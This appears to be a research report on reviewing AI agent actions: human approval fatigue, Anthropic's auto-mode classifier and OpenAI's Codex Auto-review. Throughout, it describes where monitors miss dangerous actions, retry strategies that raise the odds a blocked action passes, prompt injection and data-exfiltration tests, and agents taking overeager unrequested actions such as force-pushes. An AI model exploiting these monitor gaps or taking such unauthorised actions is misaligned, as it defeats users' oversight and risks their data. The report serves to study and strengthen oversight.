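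Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts that each contained nine figures from company filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so spending 27 minutes to check all nine figures would save time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate of faulty drafts, it mostly checked either all the figures or none. At a rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three out of four reviews, and at rates of 10% or more it checked every figure in every review.

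In the main test, 30% of the 40 drafts contained a planted error, but Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it caught every error in the same drafts. Using the stated time values, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

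Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the harm came entirely from checking less. Skipping a full check was a sensible response to the false rate, because 3% of ten hours is only 18 minutes. But a single lookup caught about a third of the errors and would have saved more time on average than it took, even if the 3% rate had been true. Adding a warning to treat the agent's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

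The experiment tested only one model, with planted errors and with costs written into its instructions. It also could not test whether the escape rate stays constant as agents improve, because nine lookups covered the whole draft and caught every error.

### How many clean audits justify skipping review?

The shop can stop reviewing orders if the fault rate q is below q*, but it has to estimate q from drafts that it has checked thoroughly. If q were equal to q*, 0.85%, the chance of finding no fault in n drafts would be (1 − 0.0085)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 352, so the shop needs 352 clean audits in a row, or about 3/q*, to be 95% confident that q is low enough.

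Once the shop has chosen an acceptable fault rate, this count does not depend on how reviewers search. It assumes that the audits are independent and find every fault, and that the agent will do the same kind of work unchecked. If auditors find only nine faults in ten, the shop needs about 390 clean audits. If one audit finds a fault, the shop needs about 560 audits in all. If an escaped fault costs ten times as much, it needs about 3,600. Even an agent with a fault rate of 0.1% has a 30% chance of failing the original test.

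Audits were useful in Lijo's experiment. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts its fault rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence if the briefs count as independent. That assumption is generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. Still, a full check broke even at a fault rate of 4.5%, so the review was probably unnecessary. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither approach produced errors.

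### What reviewers do when time is short

In practice, the length of the queue often determines how long a review lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. A clerk with eight hours a day can give 39 drafts 12.3 minutes each. If 100 drafts arrive, each gets 4.8 minutes, and 38 faults per 1,000 escape instead of 8.5. Another minute on each draft would then prevent about 4.5 minutes of damage, so the shop should pay for more review time. Naito warns that extra capacity only postpones the overload while the load keeps growing by a steady percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years.

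US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and a promotion typically cuts the time they are allowed by 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As the allowed time roughly halved, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

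Examiners might grant more patents as they gain experience, but Frakes and Wasserman could separate this effect from that of having less time because promotions did not follow years of service exactly and some raised pay without cutting the time allowed per application. Supervisors also assigned most applications at random within a technical field. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The patents they granted were also less likely to succeed in Europe and Japan, where examiners spend more time on each application.

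Haste led patent examiners to approve more applications because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. When they cut the search short, they miss a larger share of the applications they should refuse. A permission prompt would create the same bias toward approval if reviewers had to explain a refusal but could approve with a click.

An older online experiment tested how time pressure affects people who receive AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 participants to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, each working either with or without timers on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once and others only after answering for themselves. The table leaves out those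 who received a mixture of the three kinds of help.

| Help | Seconds per puzzle, no timer / timer | Accuracy score, no timer / timer | Poor advice followed, no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% | – |
| AI advice first | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% | 36% / 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, those with a timer worked almost twice as fast and scored only slightly lower. But they followed poor advice much more often, and their scores held up because most of the advice was good. An agent's reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes, so the last column is the better guide to the miss rate. With a timer, asking people to answer before seeing the advice made them less likely to follow poor advice but took 14 seconds longer. In a separate experiment, 159 people alternated between the two conditions, and those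 who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time it overturned a correct estimate. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The effect of time pressure may depend on the task. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools, while *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites one in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

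Extra time does not help if reviewers spend it on the wrong material. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive explanations made people much slower but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely in cases where its prediction was wrong. Time a reviewer spends reading an agent's arguments for its own action should therefore not count as time spent looking for faults.

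### Making reviews both faster and more accurate

A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per debt case to verify more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented judgment entirely. The researchers then built an assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the case files.

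The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching through documents, such as verifying the balance owed, where the assistant cut errors by 62% and time by 30%. The highlighted passages reduce m in the search model and raise the drift rate in the drift-diffusion model, so the students did not have to give up accuracy for speed.

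The study has stronger evidence that the assistant reduced false alarms than that it reduced misses. On the requirements serious enough to block a judgment, students wrongly rejected 18% of sound cases without the assistant and 9% with it. But there were only 11 defective cases of this kind, and students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. Students accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them.

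The students also had up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues suggest that under the court's four-minute limit, the assistant might help people catch more defects than unaided reviewers do but save less time, because both groups could reach the limit.

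## How well do people catch the errors they are asked to catch?

The law students who reviewed default judgments had up to ten minutes per case. A developer supervising a coding agent uses permission prompts to allow or refuse individual actions, often answering in seconds and perhaps dozens of times a day. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, most of those who answered such prompts approved a clearly dangerous command.

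### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, when it made a classifier the default reviewer in its coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful.

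The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not fall.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people too, so a person adds less as a second reviewer than you would expect from the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

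Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and published these results to justify a change to that product. With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting matters more. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people might read more carefully when they are. But a command that the vendor had inserted may have had little to do with the tester's task, which should have made it easier to spot than a mistake the agent made on its own.

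Anthropic also does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the decline during a session reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Nor did the company report how often either reviewer blocked acceptable commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

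The software developer Simon Willison responded that 11% of the dangerous actions would still get past the classifier. No outside team seems to have repeated the experiment.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode. The comparison could also be misleading if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more readily than the other.

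### What approval rates can show

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many of them click by reflex, but even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were wrong. We can't tell whether 97% is too high without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Closer reading may explain part of the gap between 3% and 39%, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

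Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts burdensome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such settings to reported problems with users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a Python script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

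### When reviewers see more

Whether users catch an error can depend heavily on what the approval prompt shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must send an auditor summary totals from some invoices, and nothing else. Planted instructions lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

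The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first display had a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

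| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Restriction and consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with a range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. People also refused slightly more safe requests as the displays became more detailed, and even with the best display they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

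Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their misses partly reflect differing opinions about what counts as excessive. About 88% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might have welcomed, while 35% let it read private messages.

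### Looking without finding

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 defects with available results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

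In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, programmers produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

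A better display can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the child's ticket price, and only three people noticed.

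After testing three alternatives in the second study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the third study, people who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, but too few people took part for that difference to mean much. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

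People may be even less likely to notice when an attacker has turned an agent against them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 2.7% of 303 participants identified this kind of deception, although 75.3% felt confident they could perceive AI risks.

### Why attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Hossain and colleagues cite two computer security studies that long predate coding agents. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without considering them when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. Habituation is therefore stronger for some kinds of prompts than for others.

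People who supervise agents have the same problem, called approval fatigue, in which they pay less attention as permission prompts pile up. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The real decline may be larger, because people do not always notice or admit that they have stopped reading. The researchers warn against software that learns from past approvals, since it may treat a tired user's clicks as a preference.

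Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. This is partly a sensible response to the odds. In the search model, the best review is shorter when faults are less common, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless commands has good reason to think an odd-looking one is harmless too. But people may look less carefully without considering how much damage the rare error would do.

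The experiments broadly fit this explanation. People caught 13.6% of errors when a session had one dangerous prompt, 39% of silent defects when a third of the tasks had one, and 60% of excessive actions when seven of 18 actions were excessive. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and the participants in skill, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A recent failure can restore people's attention, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

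Knowing about the risks does not seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, and the difference remained. Careful review of code did not carry over to actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

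### What a reviewer is worth

The catch rates can now go into the cost calculation. Suppose one action in a hundred is wrong, with L = 1,000, A = 10 and c = 1. Acting at once and abstaining then both have an expected cost of 10. Let h be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches and f the false alarm rate. The expected cost of checking is

c + p(1 − h)L + [ph + (1 − p)f]A

The reviewer's value is the difference between this and 10. The inputs below are illustrative. For Anthropic's testers, f is set at 3%, which is an upper guess because users refuse 3% of all prompts in practice and some of those refusals are correct. For the classifier, f is set at 0.4%.

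| Reviewer | Errors caught (h) | False alarms (f) | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, whole experiment | 13.6% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | −0.80 |
| Volunteers shown a short description | 45% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| Lay users asked about every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 4.3 |
| Volunteers shown the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 5.1 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 7.8 |

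The testers' review does only slightly more good than harm. A tester's approval lowers the risk that the action is wrong only from 1% to 0.89%, while the classifier's approval lowers it to 0.11%. The guess about false alarms matters little here, because even if the testers never refused an acceptable action, their review would be worth only 0.35. After 50 prompts, their review does more harm than good, because it catches very few bad actions, blocks some good ones, and still counts as a loss of 1.

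These are also the most favourable stakes for a check. With the other inputs unchanged, the testers' review is worth doing only when L is between about 964 and 1,006, while the classifier's is worth doing when L is between about 127 and 8,065. An agent whose reviewer performed like the testers should almost always act or abstain without asking for a review.

The middle three rows probably make review look better than it is, because people achieved those catch rates when 40% to 50% of the requests were wrong, rather than 1%. The rows also use the same cost of 1 for every reviewer, although people took twice as long to read the fuller displays. Even so, they suggest that human review can be worthwhile at high stakes when the reviewer is alert and can see what the action will do.

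### What makes human review better

Letting software approve safe actions, so that people review only the rest, did not help users catch more errors in Yan's experiment. One group had a model that approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. These users blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who judged all 18. In theory, filtering should counteract both habituation and rarity, because people see fewer prompts and a larger share of them deserve a refusal. But the average session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in.

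That result matters for any system where people can overrule a classifier. With the numbers above, the classifier blocks about 13 of every 1,000 actions, nine bad and four good. If users overruled it as often as Yan's participants approved the excessive actions, about four of the nine bad actions would go ahead. This would cost about 4,000, while allowing all four good actions would save only 40. People might take a warning about a destructive command more seriously than one about an unrequested phone call, but a designer should test this before relying on it.

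Letting users write rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In another of Yan's groups, each participant set rules for when the agent could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. Each rule could be always, never or only after asking, and participants chose asking for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people without such rules. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, though Yan did not test this.

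Asking people to approve a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one that they can relate to their goal. This works only if the agent follows the plan. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, even though an agent can depart from it. Software should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, some developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. Of these, 59% wanted the agent to check with them before departing from the plan.

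Prompts should also show what an action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products are a single line containing a raw command. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how the action can be undone, which would help users save their attention for irreversible actions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to code less often approved four types of sensitive action without close review, but these developers might simply be more careful by nature.

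The source of this evidence matters. In the study of invoices and similar requests, the display used a record of the agent's actions that was independent of the agent's own account. The browser agent's new display relied on that agent's reasoning, so when that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display put a green tick next to the requirement. This may help explain why people became more confident in wrong answers.

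Finally, a developer can test reviewers by planting fake dangerous requests that do nothing if approved. Anthropic's vendor did this once per tester to measure a catch rate. If tests were repeated, refusals would be needed more often, which could make errors feel less rare to the reviewer. For example, if 1% of real requests are wrong and 2% of all prompts are tests, about 3% of prompts should be refused.

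The closest evidence that this would help comes from the 36 programmers. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks addressed the task's actual requirements, and they recognised more of the defects those checks exposed, though they did not check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The programmers' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that people cannot judge their own catch rate well even after seeing their mistakes.

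Planting errors for a reviewer to find can measure their catch rate, but only with enough planted errors. A reviewer who catches eight of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A team can get a usable average sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. It should also spread the tests across the working day, because a reviewer who catches most errors early in the day may approve nearly everything by the fiftieth prompt.

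## How do deployed agents decide which actions to hold?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve nearly every command and file change. In its auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions through and a classifier reviews the rest, so users see few prompts. When Anthropic released the mode as a preview, *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

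### How auto mode sorts actions

The rules let the agent read and search files without review, because these actions change nothing. They also let through commands the user has allowed. But auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect the edits and revert them with version control. In the terms of the parcel example, reading has an L close to zero and project edits have a low U. But a file may contain a password that a later action could send somewhere, and version control restores only saved versions. Auto mode therefore asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside its working folders. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also checks whether there are any and gives the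 classifier the result. This check is quick and shows whether the command can do lasting damage.

Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier is a language model with a written policy. By default, it blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The agent may delete jobs it started, but it may delete a database it did not create only if the user named that database.

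One of the rules lets an agent clear a hold without waiting for a person. If the agent proposes to delete a folder but gives its location only as a variable, the classifier may be unable to determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The block clears if the agent repeats the command with the actual location written out.

Under the policy, a user's permission covers only what the user specifies. Telling the agent that it can "force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of some code, doesn't authorize a force-push unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, although it can get lost when the software condenses a long conversation. A user who needs a firm guarantee has to write a rule in the settings.

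The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, and it removes the results because they may contain planted instructions. When the company included both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Because the chosen version does not receive tool results, it cannot determine whether an agent that proposes to cancel job "abc123" looked up that ID or made it up.

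### A quick judgement and a slower one

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, it goes ahead. If the answer is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions never need this second reading, which reuses nearly all the processing from the first. Anthropic tested both stages on tool calls by its own staff, real cases of overeager behaviour, and synthetic attempts to send data out.

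| | False alarms, ordinary actions (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can reduce false alarms but can't reduce misses and may add to them. It cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions. The increase in misses is less certain because the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which about nine were missed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

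Whether this trade is a good one depends on the stakes. The second stage lets through another 10.4% of wrong actions and spares 8.1% of acceptable ones. Leaving aside its running cost, it is worth having when

0.104 p (L − A) < 0.081 (1 − p) A

If one action in a hundred is wrong and A = 10, this holds when L is below about 780. If one in a thousand is wrong, the limit rises to about 7,800. For actions that could do more damage than that, a designer should treat the first stage's objection as final. Anthropic has since moved in this direction for one kind of action, sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. The classifier should now never approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

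In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. One user had written "Clean up the PR" about a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version it tried did more good than harm. More reasoning cannot establish what the user wanted, because the conversation does not contain that information.

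### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. A false alarm usually means one retry, and the user doesn't have to watch the screen. This lowers A in the cost formula, because a refused action no longer ends the task.

The case for a strict reviewer is stronger when refusals are less disruptive. If returning the agent to work after a refusal cuts A from 10 to 1, and one action in a hundred is wrong, the second stage is worth having only when L is below about 78. But auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage alone, false alarms would use up those 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages. A stricter classifier would therefore bring back some of the prompts that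 auto mode is meant to remove.

The limit on consecutive blocks is necessary because each retry gives a dangerous action another chance of approval. If the agent tried three versions of a dangerous action and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. The classifier will probably judge similar versions alike, which would make the real figure lower for actions it recognises as dangerous. Still, an agent that is repeatedly blocked on the same action needs a different reviewer.

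The original design ended the run when there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. A single mistaken block therefore no longer ends an overnight run, but a misbehaving agent can keep trying. If the classifier returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, auto mode refuses the action.

### How auto mode did in later tests

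Among the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap persisted at every level of severity, so it does not depend on where Anthropic set the threshold for serious harm. But Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, and the way sessions were flagged could explain part of the gap. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which the classifier has just blocked an action, those sessions would contain little completed harm and would lower auto mode's percentage even if both modes caused equal harm overall.

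Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

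Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test hardly shows what auto mode adds. Ten runs of one scenario are also not ten independent trials, and with only 72 scenarios, Trajectory Labs could have missed a weakness that affects 4% of such scenarios.

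The same test did show an effect for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic paid for the comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI updated its reviewer before the results came out. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which would not have favoured Anthropic.

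### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, with an approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. Under the usual settings, the agent can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. It needs approval to exceed these limits. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy, under which the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and another under which it never asks.

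Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, or to a second Codex agent when Auto-review is on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

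The sandbox accounts for most of this convenience. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore advises users who get too many requests to extend the sandbox to the folders and commands they need before they teach the reviewer to approve more. But the sandbox limits where an agent can do damage without making that damage reversible. An agent allowed to edit a folder may also be able to destroy unsaved work in it, and the command would never reach the reviewer.

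Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and the results of its tools, though not its private reasoning. It can also look things up, but rarely does. This access can help it notice that a job number has no source, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments and to planted text. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The second figure drops to 90.2% when they include destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that in most of those misses, the reviewer approved actions that were not serious enough to stop.

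These rates do not show which company's reviewer is better, because they were measured on different cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from real overeager actions, which may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests at most 0.9% false alarms if the users were right. But people approve many requests without reading them, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

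Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Old refusals drop out of this second count, so a low, steady rate of false alarms never triggers the interruption, whereas in auto mode it eventually reaches the limit of 20 total refusals if the session is long enough. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again. If a review times out, the agent is told that the timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous. That is reasonable when the delay comes from a slow server, which has nothing to do with p, but a person's silence may mean that the case is doubtful.

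### Agents that buy things and send messages

A coding agent works largely on files that its user can restore. Agents that browse, shop or write emails more often affect other people, and their developers rely more on approval from a person. OpenAI has withdrawn its original browsing agent, which paused for confirmation when necessary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to newer products. In the agent mode of its Atlas browser, OpenAI lets users write approval checkpoints into the agent's instructions. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, unlike a gate in the harness.

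Users who connect ChatGPT to an app, such as an email account, can require approval for every action, for all changes or only for higher-risk actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that an action may need additional review if it could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. A card shows the app and the proposed action, and the user can refuse it, allow it once or, in some cases, allow all such actions in future. ChatGPT refuses some requests outright, without asking the user. Agents that companies build for their staff need human approval to make changes unless the agent's author decides otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

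OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents dots, always-on personal agents launched in September 2026 that can work on their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users write rules for what a dot may do and how a separate check takes place before it acts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the user must also pass a Face ID check for each purchase, and that the agent pays with a token and never sees the card. The agent cannot get around this check by persuasion, because it can neither read the card number nor supply the user's face.

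Other companies use different rules. Mistral's agent, Work, stops before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, as Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* explains. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a classifier to let its agent act freely when little is at stake and slow it down before more consequential actions. AWS recommends that developers sort actions into three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while the operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person.

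| Design | What triggers a hold | Who reviews | What the person sees | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | An action that no rule allows or blocks, other than reading or editing in the project | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks | A notice of a block, with the option to allow a retry | No verdict means refusal |
| Codex with Auto-review | A request to leave the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval | A second agent | Usually nothing; a warning after repeated refusals | The agent learns that the review timed out |
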